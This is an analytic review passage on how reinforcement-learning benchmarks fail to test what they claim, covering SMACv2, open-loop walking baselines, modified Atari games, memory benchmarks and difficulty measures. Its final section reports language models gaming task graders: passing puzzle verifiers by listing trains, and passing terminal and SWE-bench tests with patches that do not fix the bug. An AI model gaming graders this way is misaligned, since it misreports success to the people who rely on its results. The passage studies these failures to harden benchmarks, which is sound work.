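The replacement, SMACv2, randomizes the units and their starting positions in each episode. It also gives each type of unit its true sight range from the game and, with a small adjustment, its true attack range. The blind policy could not learn to play any of the new maps well, even those where QMIX and MAPPO both won often.

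Randomness alone doesn't make hidden information important, so Ellis and colleagues added a harder version in which only the first unit to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it. The others have to infer from that unit's behaviour which enemy to attack. At first, hiding the enemies made little difference because the software still blocked every attack on an enemy out of range, so a unit could keep trying to attack without knowing whether a target was there. As with the tinted floor in Signpost, the environment revealed something the agents were supposed to infer. After the researchers removed the blocking and gave the agents a sixth unit against five enemies, teams that could see everything came close to solving the task in some cases, while teams with the restriction struggled.

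The repair may be incomplete, and other multi-agent suites have the same problem. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that many common benchmarks require neither reasoning over time nor policies that respond to observations. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) points out that SMACv2 was released without a measure of how much the hidden information matters. The paper proposes separate measures of agents' dependence on history, the flow of private information between them, and their coordination.

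### Simulated walking without observations

It is more surprising that open-loop policies can make simulated robots walk. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this on five MuJoCo robots, including Gym's Hopper. They made each joint i follow a wave,

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where qᵢ is the joint's target position, aᵢ is the size of the swing, φᵢ shifts its timing and bᵢ shifts its centre. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and all joints share these two speeds. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, for example, a joint swings between −0.4 and 0.6 radians. If the two speeds are 10 and 5 radians per second, it spends 0.31 seconds in one half of the swing and 0.63 in the other. Hopper's three joints need at most 11 numbers, which a search algorithm tunes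 using only the return of each episode.

Over ten seeds and a million steps of training, the waves performed about as well as PPO, whose networks had 800 times as many parameters. The waves did worse than SAC overall but better in Swimmer.

The comparison favours the waves in one respect, because a conventional controller uses the current position of each joint to turn the target positions into torques. The whole system therefore uses the robot's state, even though the policy doesn't. The experiment still shows that a decent score on these tasks doesn't require a policy that uses the robot's state to correct its balance.

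An open-loop policy can show what an environment requires, but not whether a particular trained agent uses its observations. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor, SAC's performance fell quickly. A SAC agent trained with the noise learned to ignore that sensor and performed much better, so the agent trained without noise had come to depend on a reading it didn't need.

The researchers also tried both approaches on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat. In simulation, the robot walked at 0.81 metres per second with SAC's agent and 0.55 with the waves. The real robot walked at 0.04 with SAC's agent and 0.36 with the waves. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator, which did not model the motors, so its higher score there did not show that it was better at walking.

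Raffin and colleagues offer the waves as a baseline rather than a new suite, much as random weight guessing provides a baseline for the classic control tasks. Their results also suggest that adding random pushes could make observation matter more, since pushes affected the waves and sensor faults did not.

### The coin and the paddle

An agent that does use its observations may use the wrong ones. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which always lies at the far end of the level. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training. As *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) recounts, the agents had learned to run to the end of the level, not to reach the coin. Both goals earn the same reward during training, so scores on the usual levels could not show which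 one an agent had learned.

Pong contains a similar coincidence. The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good indicator of the ball's height, and trained agents use it to decide where to move. Researchers could not detect this by mapping which parts of the screen influenced the agents most, because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that tracks the ball. The shortcut became obvious only when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, because the agents then missed the ball.

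### Simplified Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of test to many games. It expanded HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games that now has over 200 variations. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes them by overwriting the console's memory during play. In Pong, it reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, resets the opponent's paddle to its previous height so that the paddle stands still.

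Most of the variations are meant to simplify the game, which the researchers take to mean that people do at least as well in the new version. An agent might fail in a harder version because it demands more skill, but that would not explain failure in an easier one.

They tested six deep-learning methods (DQN, its variants MDQN and i-DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA) on 17 games, with up to four variations each. They also tested several agents that receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. All the agents had trained only on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames. The agents had trained with sticky actions, so they could not have relied on memorised sequences.

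The researchers also recruited people through an online platform to play 15 of the games, and analysed the results of 128 of these players. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. The table gives the average scores of two of the methods and the human players in the original game and the variation.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
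|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pacman: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields move by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
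| Star Gunner: no mountains | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games but did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pacman. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, and the other deep methods generally lost more. PPO outscored the average participant in 12 of the original games but in only two of the variations.

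Blüml and colleagues measure the change after subtracting the score of random play. If M is a player's score and R is the random score, the change is

[ (M_modified − R_modified) − (M_original − R_original) ] / |M_original − R_original|.

In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. Measured from that baseline, PPO's fall from 18 to −15 is a drop of 85 per cent. The average person gained only three points, but this is a 55 per cent improvement because people had barely beaten random play at first. After its fall, PPO was still only about three points behind them.

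The formula also doesn't correct for changes in how many points things are worth. In one variation of Asterix, random play scores nine times as much as in the original, probably because things are worth more points. IMPALA, C51 and the human players all appear to improve enormously in that variation.

The human results have other weaknesses. Everyone played the variation last, so they had had more practice. The groups were small, with at least eight people per game, and in Freeway, at least, the instructions said that the cars would be stopped. Practice could explain modest gains like the one in Breakout, but it is unlikely to explain the rise in the average Frostbite score from 1,373 to 7,540. None of these weaknesses explains why the agents' scores collapsed.

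Some agents did better on the variations. IMPALA's average score across all of them stayed above that of expert human players in the original games. SCoBots, which identify the objects on the screen and choose actions with a decision tree, had the smallest overall drop, about 20 per cent. Colour changes barely affected agents that work with objects, but many gameplay changes still affected them.

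### Is the benchmark, the method or the agent at fault?

A drop in score is primarily evidence about the trained agent. The Pong agent trained with PPO cannot reliably return the ball without the opponent's help, whatever its score in the original game.

Retraining on the modified game can show whether the training method is also at fault. Delfosse and colleagues retrained PPO this way for 10 million frames with three seeds. In Pong with the motionless opponent, the original agent scored −12.6 and the retrained one scored 18.1. In a version of Boxing where the player can punch with only one arm, the scores were 1.9 and 82.2. PPO can evidently learn these games without the shortcut, but the original Pong did not require it to.

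The results differed for Kangaroo and Donkey Kong. People did far better than in the original games when the enemies were removed from Kangaroo and the falling barrels from Donkey Kong, but PPO scored zero even after retraining. Without enemies to punch, rewards in Kangaroo are hard to reach by chance, and PPO probably never found any to learn from. This is still a failure of the method, but one of exploration rather than reliance on shortcuts.

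Methods can also learn different policies from the same original game. IMPALA lost only three points in the modified Pong. Two versions of PPO that received images showing only the objects scored 12 there, while the ordinary version scored −15. The choice of method therefore matters, but it is less clear why. Blüml and colleagues attribute IMPALA's robustness to its network in one place and to its training procedure in another, and they did not vary the two separately.

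Whether the benchmark is at fault depends on what one takes its score to mean. Following the opponent's paddle is a good way to win at the original Pong, so the game works as a contest in collecting points. It fails as a test of whether an agent can track a ball, because agents with and without that skill can get the same score. In Kangaroo, the agents were trained on points, which the game awards for punches, and they prefer punching enemies to rescuing the young kangaroo. Blüml and colleagues call this misalignment, but the mistake is to treat those points as a measure of rescuing.

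The comparison with people is also harsh on the agents because an adult playing Breakout already knows that a ball is still a ball when it turns red, while an agent trained only on the original game has no evidence that colour is irrelevant. A single policy could play the original and recoloured versions well, which satisfies Irpan and Song's condition for fair tests of generalisation, but nothing in the training favours that policy over one that depends on colour. The study's title is also broader than its finding, since Blüml and colleagues use "intelligence" to mean specifically the ability to adapt to such simplifications.

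### Memory and the game of Battleship

Changing the environment works best when someone already suspects a particular shortcut. Researchers can check more systematically whether an environment rewards memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment memory-improvable if an agent with more information about the state does better than one with less, all other factors being roughly equal. If the extra information doesn't help an agent, remembering it won't help either.

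Their main illustration is Battleship. In the benchmark version, the agent fires at a 10 by 10 grid that hides four ships covering 14 squares. Each shot costs 1 point, the agent earns 100 once it has sunk all four ships, and the software prevents it from firing at the same square twice. The agent can receive one of three kinds of observation:

- its last shot and whether it hit
- a grid of all its hits and misses so far
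- the same grid with the positions of the ships

Firing at random takes about 94 shots on average, for a return of around 6. An agent that sees the ships needs only 14 shots, for a return of 86. An agent with the grid of hits and misses should score between these two, because it can search around a hit and skip gaps where no remaining ship would fit. An agent that sees only its last shot could do as well as the agent with the grid if it remembered the earlier shots. Even with perfect memory, its average return would stay below 86, because the record of past shots doesn't fully reveal where the ships are.

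The general definition is slightly too broad, because seeing hidden information can raise an agent's score even when memory cannot. If an agent has to guess the result of a coin toss, seeing the coin raises its success rate from 50 to 100 per cent, but no amount of memory would help. For Battleship, Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the upper limit with a strong strategy that reasons only from past shots.

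### When a recurrent network wins for other reasons

A popular test of memory hides either the positions or the velocities of a simulated robot's joints, so the agent has to work out the missing quantities from earlier observations. Papers commonly report that an agent with a recurrent network beats one without memory, and they credit memory for the improvement.

Tao and colleagues added a comparison with a memoryless agent that sees the full state. This agent should do at least as well as the recurrent agent, which has to reconstruct part of that state. Over 30 seeds per task, the recurrent agent did better more often than not, for example on the versions of the Ant and Walker robot tasks that showed it only positions. Recovering the hidden quantities can't explain this, since the memoryless agent already had them. The recurrent network must have helped in some other way, perhaps by being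 easier to train or better at representing a good policy.

An invented set of returns shows how this undermines the usual test.

| | Part of the state hidden | Full state |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless agent | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Recurrent agent | 3,000 | 3,200 |

The recurrent agent also gains 700 when it sees the full state and has nothing to reconstruct, so a good part of the 2,000 gain in the first column may have little to do with memory. If a paper reported only the first column, readers would attribute the whole gain to memory.

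Other settings can have the same effect. Tao and colleagues found that agents on the Walker task with only velocities visible did better as their networks were widened from 32 to 256 units per layer. In a maze, agents generally did better when they trained on 256 copies of it at once instead of 64, for the same total number of steps. If a new memory method is tested with a larger network or more copies than its rival, its advantage may come from those differences.

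Tao and colleagues' suite, POBAX, fixes such settings for each environment. It includes Battleship, mazes, robots seen only through a camera and a version of the survival game Crafter that hides the agent's inventory, so the agent has to remember what it has collected. It also keeps two of the masked robot tasks, Walker and HalfCheetah with only velocities visible. For these, Tao and colleagues made the comparison fair by giving the agent with the full state a recurrent network too, and the extra information then did improve its score. Three memory methods all scored between the agents with less information and the upper limits, as expected if they were recovering part of the missing information.

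Memory improvability still depends on how well the agents train. An earlier benchmark suggested that memory doesn't help in Battleship, a result that Tao and colleagues attribute to differences in tuning and testing. They also left their hardest maze out of the suite because its rewards were too rare for any of the three methods to explore it successfully. An agent surely has to remember where it has been in such a maze, but the scores won't show that if nobody can train an agent to solve it. So a gap is good evidence that the missing information matters to a particular kind of learner, but there may be no gap because the learner failed for another reason.

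### The three checks applied to Signpost

The tinted version of Signpost shows how these checks complement each other. The sign is red or blue at random, so a policy that ignores its observations and always turns left gets the reward in 50 of 100 episodes. The trained agent gets it in 98, so it must be using something it sees, but the comparison doesn't show whether it uses the sign or the floor.

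Next, suppose the laboratory trains two memoryless agents and shows one of them the sign's colour at the fork. Both score 98, because the other can already get the answer from the tint. A high score in this environment is therefore no evidence of memory, though a particular recurrent agent might still remember the sign.

To find out, the laboratory has to remove the tint and run the same trained policy again. If the agent still scores 98, it remembers the colour. If it scores 50, it was probably relying on the floor, though an unfamiliar floor might also have confused it. Only this last experiment can show what the agent learned, and the laboratory wouldn't think to run it unless it already suspected the floor.

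## Do computed difficulty measures predict how deep agents learn?

A difficulty measure can be computed from the environment alone, whereas every check on Signpost requires a trained agent. But the measure is useful only if it predicts how agents built on neural networks learn, and the evidence on that conflicts. In 2023, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective horizon ranks environments by difficulty about as well as the results of a second learning algorithm do. In 2025, Conserva and colleagues found that a model using the effective horizon and two other measures explained 9 per cent of the variation in a deep agent's results.

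### Environments with every state listed

Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments (67 from Atari, 55 from Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid), to calculate difficulty measures for real benchmarks. For each one, a program tried every action in every state it could reach and stored the reward and the next state. It then merged states that had the same screen, gave the same rewards and led to the same next states. With the complete table, they could calculate the exact Q-values of any policy, including the optimal policy and one that acts at random.

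The size of the tables limited episodes to 200 steps. In nearly all the Atari environments, the emulator repeats each action for 30 frames, so the agent acts twice a second and a ten-step episode covers five seconds of play.

The table below counts the environments by whether PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps and whether an agent could play optimally by always taking the action with the highest Q-value under random play.

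| | PPO succeeds | PPO fails |
|---|---|---|
| Best action under random play is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Best action under random play is not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 per cent of the environments in the top row and 29 per cent of those in the bottom row. The top row contains about two-thirds of all the environments. In these, an agent only has to find out which action works best if it acts randomly afterwards, without planning or repeatedly revising its estimates as its policy improves. That can take a lot of experience, but it is a modest demand for benchmarks used to compare sophisticated learning methods.

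The two-thirds figure includes all 33 MiniGrid worlds, which are bound to be in the top row because they reward only reaching a goal. Without them, the share falls to 71 of 122, or 58 per cent. The short episodes are a more important limitation. In Breakout, the best action under random play is optimal when the episode lasts 10 or 20 steps. With 100 steps, the agent would have to plan 74 steps ahead before random play became a reliable guide, and with 200 steps it would have to plan 105. Freeway stays in the top row up to 70 steps and drops out at 100. The figure therefore describes the opening moments of these games, whereas published scores usually come from whole games.

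Whole games have too many states to list, but Laidlaw and colleagues could still run GORP, their simple algorithm based on random playouts, on deterministic versions of seven games. Planning only one step ahead, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and just one of them in three others, so an agent can apparently play fairly well this way even where it can't play optimally.

### The effective horizon and its rivals

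PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 environments and DQN in 117. For these environments, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the number of steps each algorithm needed with the number each theoretical bound predicts. The rank correlation is 1 if the actual and predicted step counts put the environments in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The typical error is the median factor by which a prediction was too high or too low.

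| Prediction | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 55 billion |
| Trying everything by random play | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Seeking unfamiliar states | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |
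| Steps needed by the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The last row is useful for comparison. How long DQN took predicts how environments rank in difficulty for PPO about as well as the effective horizon does, but it predicts the actual number of steps PPO needs much better.

The correlations leave out environments where the agent failed, so Laidlaw and colleagues also used each bound to predict whether the agent would succeed. With the best cut-off, predictions from the effective horizon were correct for 86 per cent of environments for both PPO and DQN. Always predicting success would be correct for 61 per cent with PPO and 75 per cent with DQN, so the improvement over that baseline is much larger for PPO. For DQN, the planning window was almost as accurate, at 85 per cent.

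The 155 environments are also less varied than they may seem, because 28 of the 67 Atari environments are versions of four games (Breakout, Freeway, Pong and Atlantis) with different episode lengths. Longer episodes tend to be harder and to have a larger effective horizon, which strengthens the correlation between effective horizon and difficulty. But the bound for exhaustive search also grows with episode length, and its correlation is only 0.24 for PPO, so episode length can't be the main reason the effective horizon correlates with difficulty.

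The results on reward shaping are much weaker. Shaping adds small rewards for progress, such as moving closer to the goal or opening a door, and is meant to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid worlds and predicted how much each would change the number of steps needed. For PPO, predictions from the effective horizon correlated with the real changes at 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the planning window. For DQN, the planning window predicted the changes better, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.35 for the effective horizon.

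Reward shaping usually made little difference to how fast the agents learned, and the effective horizon greatly overstated its effect. The paper describes these predictions as accurate, but they were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Bounds that ignore rewards, and therefore predict no change, were off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9.

The effective horizon is more useful for explaining why some environments are easy than for finding out whether PPO will work, because building and analysing the table for one environment took up to about five days, while a training run usually took between two and eight hours. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the effective horizon to work. The paper studies models that choose each action as if their later actions would follow their original behaviour, and suggests that deep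 reinforcement learning approximates such models. In 140 small random environments, the size of the resulting inconsistency rose with the estimated effective horizon, but this experiment didn't test either quantity on deep agents.

### The same environments with sticky actions

For their later paper, Laidlaw and colleagues added sticky actions to all 155 BRIDGE environments. In more than half of them, always choosing the action with the highest expected return, as if all later actions would be random, still earned at least 95 per cent of the optimal return, with the lowest possible return counted as zero.

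They then ran SQIRL, the version of GORP that estimates Q-values with a neural network, for 5 million steps. PPO solved 96 of the environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. When two algorithms solved the same environments, the rank correlation between the numbers of steps they needed was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN. In six full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two.

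This is good evidence that random exploration, a little planning and ordinary regression are enough for many of these environments. It is less direct evidence for the effective horizon, because the experiment compares algorithms with each other and doesn't correlate their results with the stochastic effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned SQIRL generously, trying five planning depths in each environment and searching for the smallest number of episodes that worked. The reported step counts leave out this search.

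### From Colosseum to Pharos

Conserva and Rauber tested other difficulty measures in 2022 with Colosseum, their package of small environments. They ran four deep agents, including DQN, and five algorithms that store a value for every state. The deep agents received a vector identifying the state, such as the agent's coordinates in a grid.

In environments that run continuously and where any policy eventually visits every state, UCRL2 was the best table-based algorithm, and its regret rose with both the diameter and the environmental value norm. Among the deep agents, DQN performed best and was affected more by the diameter, while the other three were affected more by the value norm.

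Conserva and Rauber concluded that the measures apply beyond small tabular problems, but they judged these relationships from plots. Their time limits also affected some scores. Bootstrapped DQN often reached its 40-minute limit and had to continue with the best policy it had found, so its regret partly reflects how slowly it computes.

Which environments were harder also depended on the algorithm. Q-learning had an average normalised regret of 0.85 in those environments and 0.38 in ones where the agent needs a suitable policy to reach every state. UCRL2 had lower regret in the first group (0.17) than in the second (0.28).

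In September 2025, the same two researchers and Remo Sasso published a much less favourable result. They built Pharos, a software library that can show an agent the same underlying environment as an image or as a vector describing the full state. The effective horizon and the other measures are identical for both, so any difference in learning comes from representation difficulty, the part of an environment's difficulty that depends on the form of the observations.

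They used four classes of environment: simple grids, Frozen Lake (a grid with holes), and imitations of Freeway and Breakout. The grids have fewer than 100 states, and the games have millions. They trained DQN with five seeds on each version, for 50,000 steps in the grids and 600,000 in the games.

Whether agents observed vectors or images made a large difference, but neither form was always better. In a deterministic 4 by 4 frozen lake, DQN scored an average of 0.98 with vectors and 0.00 with images. In one version of Breakout, it scored 34 with vectors and 50 with images. Conserva and colleagues suggest that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions and learn less well from a long vector that lists many separate objects than from two coordinates.

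They then tried to predict DQN's regret from a weighted sum of the logarithms of the effective horizon, the reciprocal gaps and the diameter, plus constants for the class of environment and the type of observation. R-squared is the share of the variation in regret that such a model reproduces.

| Data in the model | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.09 |
| Images only | 0.3 |
| Vectors only | 0.6 |
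| Frozen lake only | 0.96 |
| Breakout only | 0.92 |
| Freeway only | 0.67 |
| Simple grids only | 0.42 |

The useful predictors also varied by environment class. All three measures were statistically significant in frozen lake, but only the diameter was significant in the simple grids. None was significant in Freeway, where only the type of observation mattered. Conserva and colleagues conclude that measures computed from the underlying states are poor predictors by themselves, and that representation is often the larger source of difficulty.

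### Why the studies disagree

Images alone can't explain the difference, because the effective horizon still predicted learning well in BRIDGE, where agents learned from images in 122 of the 155 environments (all the Atari and Procgen ones). But each BRIDGE environment had only one type of observation, so the study could not show how much a different type would have changed the results.

Much of the contrast comes from the form of the Pharos model. Images hurt DQN in the grids and helped it in the games, but the model adds the same constant for images everywhere. Suppose regret in a grid is 80 with images and 20 with vectors, and in Breakout it is 20 with images and 80 with vectors. The average is 50 for each class and each type of observation, so a model that adds a constant for each predicts 50 every time. Its R-squared is zero, even though the type of observation changes regret by 60 in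 both environments.

Fitting images and vectors separately avoids this problem. For vectors, the R-squared is then 0.6, close to the 0.66 and 0.55 that come from squaring BRIDGE's rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74. The comparison is rough, because the Pharos model uses three measures and several constants. For images, the R-squared is still only 0.3.

The logarithm is another odd choice for the effective horizon, which is already an exponent. With three actions, raising the horizon from 5 to 10 multiplies the predicted number of steps by 243, and raising it from 10 to 20 multiplies it by 59,049. In a model based on the logarithm, these two changes are equal. The rank correlations in the BRIDGE study don't depend on such choices.

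The studies also measured different outcomes. BRIDGE counts the steps until an agent finds an optimal policy, while Pharos adds up the reward lost during training, called regret. Suppose the best possible return is 100 and training lasts 1,000 episodes. One agent earns 99 from the start and never improves, for a regret of 1,000. Another earns nothing for 500 episodes and then 100 in each of the rest, for a regret of 50,000. By BRIDGE's measure, the first agent fails and the second succeeds, although the first has far less regret. Conserva and Rauber had themselves argued that a difficulty measure should specify which of these outcomes it is meant to predict.

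The small number of classes makes the high figures in Pharos hard to trust as well. The returns that Conserva and colleagues list cover only six versions of frozen lake, in two sizes. With two types of observation, that gives 12 data points for a model with four predictors and a constant. Four meaningless predictors would reach an R-squared of 0.36 on average. The model's 0.96 is far above that, but it is puzzling that the effect of observation type was not significant, because DQN's returns in frozen lake were almost zero with images and between 0.71 and 0.98 with vectors. Slow learning might explain this, if the agents with vectors lost most of their reward before they succeeded.

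### What the effective horizon leaves out

The effective horizon ignores generalisation, a limitation that Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge and that even a perfect statistical model would not remove. GORP learns what to do at each step separately, whereas a neural network that learns to return the ball in Pong can use the same skill in the next rally.

In a version of Pong with 30 steps, GORP needed over 80 million steps to find an optimal policy, while PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000. The paper puts the prediction from the effective horizon at about 5 billion. (The value of 14.9 that it lists for this environment would imply over 300 trillion.)

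Generalisation probably matters more as episodes get longer, because similar situations recur. In Laidlaw and colleagues' sticky-action experiments, PPO solved Breakout at all eight episode lengths, but needed about 140,000 training steps for 10-step episodes and 3.7 million for 200-step episodes. SQIRL, which uses a neural network but explores only at random, solved only the three shortest versions.

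For the deterministic versions of the same environments, the listed effective horizon rises from 4.1 to 114.9, so the predicted number of steps rises from about 30,000 to nearly 10⁷⁴. The predictions put the eight lengths in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the prediction for the longest version is useless. A measure can therefore have a high rank correlation and still leave out most of what makes learning feasible.

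The Pharos experiments also support this. Tabular Q-learning beat DQN in the small grids, but DQN learned to play the imitation of Breakout, which tabular Q-learning failed to solve in the time available. When there are millions of states, an algorithm that learns about each one separately benefits little from its experience. A network can apply what it learns in one state to others, but how much it can do so depends on the observations, so generalisation is connected to representation difficulty. Only the separate complexity term in SQIRL's bound accounts for this.

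The two sets of results are therefore compatible. With the usual observations and short episodes, the effective horizon is a good guide to which environments will be harder for PPO and DQN, but it can't predict what happens when the observations change. Pharos's conclusion that such measures are generally poor predictors of how deep agents learn depends too heavily on the single model with an R-squared of 0.09.

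### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would combine the two designs by training PPO and DQN on each BRIDGE environment, where the effective horizon is already known, with images and with vectors. Every run would use the same number of steps, and researchers would record the steps needed to find an optimal policy and the total regret. If the rank correlation stayed near 0.8 for both types of observation, the effective horizon would capture a part of difficulty that is largely independent of representation. If the correlation held for images but fell sharply for vectors, the original result would depend on how well image-processing networks suit game screens.

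Another version could shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way. The images would contain the same information, but a convolutional network could make little use of it because it detects patterns among neighbouring pixels.

Adding one new type of observation to the original design would take 3,100 runs (155 environments × two algorithms × two settings × five seeds). If each run takes two to eight hours, 50 graphics processors would finish them in one to three weeks. Comparing short and long episodes would also show how quickly the measure deteriorates as episodes get longer.

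Finding a measure that includes representation is harder. Policy information capacity and its variant partly include it, because they use random networks that act on the observations, but both misranked some of the robot-arm tasks that Nkhumise and colleagues tested in 2026. Nkhumise and colleagues write that there is still no unified way to measure difficulty in environments too large for a table. They recommend testing any new measure first on families of closely related tasks whose order of difficulty is already known. Such a family could include versions of one environment with different types of observation.

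One could base a difficulty measure on SQIRL's regression step by collecting episodes of random play, training the intended network to predict their returns from the observations, and counting how many episodes it needs before the actions it rates highest earn a good return. This would not require a complete table of states, and the result would change if the observations did. The measure would still underestimate agents that explore better as they learn, as PPO seems to do in Breakout.

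The result would apply only to the network and algorithm used. In all ten deterministic versions of Freeway that Conserva and colleagues list, DQN received more reward with images than with vectors. PPO received more with vectors in nine of the ten, though many of PPO's differences were small compared with the variation between seeds.

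## Do environments for language-model agents have the same faults?

An Atari game's score is by definition whatever the game counts. Most computer tasks have no built-in score. If a language-model agent has to repair a program or order a cab, somebody has to write a grader that checks whether the agent succeeded, and the grader can be wrong about an attempt.

### A task, a workspace and a grader

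*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical environment of this kind. It imitates a smartphone with 12 apps, which the agent operates through 101 tools. In one task, the agent must message several colleagues about who should order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The clock keeps running while the model generates text. The grader compares only the actions that change something, such as sending a message, with a list that human annotators wrote. Details such as ID numbers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text.

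Developers can use the grader's verdict as a score, a training reward or both. Froger and colleagues tested their grader on 450 hand-labelled runs. Of the runs it passed, 99 per cent had succeeded, and it passed 95 per cent of all the successful runs. With a language model as the only judge, the figures were 53 and 83 per cent, so nearly half of the runs it passed had failed.

In training, the verdict is usually all the algorithm knows about the quality of an attempt. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt the same task several times and gives attempt *i*, with reward rᵢ, an advantage of

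Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the grader passes two of eight attempts, one of them wrongly. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the six failed attempts each get an advantage of −0.58 and the two passed attempts each get 1.73, which means the algorithm reinforces the wrong attempt as strongly as the right one.

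If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds half the time will have both successes and failures among its eight attempts more than 99 per cent of the time, but for a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts, or 99 times, the figure is only 8 per cent. An environment that is useful for training one model may therefore be useless for a much weaker or stronger one, even with a perfect grader.

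Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two identical models, changing only the grader, to isolate its effect. Each puzzle lists some trains and asks for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "it carries a red car". The loose grader checked only whether the answer gave every listed train the right direction, so a model could pass by listing the trains one by one. The strict grader first renamed the trains and their cars, so that a list of the original names would fail but a real rule would still work.

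Midway through training, the reward of the model trained with the loose grader began to diverge from what the strict grader would have given it, and the gap kept growing. For the model trained with the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers a single type of puzzle, but the grader is the only deliberate difference between the models.

Renaming can also test trained models, much as hiding the opponent does in Pong. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts of this kind in GPT-5-mini's answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. They found none in the answers of models trained without this kind of reinforcement learning.

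### How often can an agent pass without doing the work?

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks. They told three models to look for ways to pass each task without solving it, without showing them the grader's code. The models passed in 4,848 runs. Another language model read these runs and judged that 75 per cent had bypassed the task and the rest had solved it. The bypasses covered 409 tasks, or 22 per cent of those audited. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no mistakes.

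For 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark on which Pi and colleagues reported their gain, the models found a way to pass the grader without doing the work. A model looking for a false pass could therefore have found one in about half of the tasks, but this doesn't mean that half of the published passes are false.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026; a different Rajan from the one behind MDP Playground) confirmed false passes by running code. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported bug in a real software project and the project's tests decide whether it succeeded. A model wrote up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan compared each passing patch with the task's reference fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to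 12 inputs. A task counted as faulty if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix on any input.

Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8 per cent, averaged over three runs. Since the tests hadn't changed, the rate depends on the attacker as well as the grader, just as a measure of difficulty depends on both the environment and the kind of learner.

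The matching figures of 22 per cent in the two audits are a coincidence. Unlike the attackers in the terminal audit, Rajan's attacker saw the tests and the start of the reference fix. When Rajan hid the fix from Sonnet 5.5, its rate fell to 32.0 per cent. The sample is also small, with 49 tasks from only two projects. Even if those tasks had been chosen at random, finding 11 faulty ones would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 13 and 36 per cent.

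When the attacker, a model told to cheat, couldn't see the reference fix, it wrote 91 supposedly wrong patches that passed the tests. Running the code showed, as the tests alone could not, that 28 of them were the reference fix. In those cases the model had solved the task, perhaps because the correct fix was the shortest patch that passed.

But a patch can differ from the reference and still be valid. The rates for the two attackers fall to 8.2 and 21.8 per cent when the count includes only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. Rajan then audited newer benchmarks and runs by models that nobody had told to cheat.

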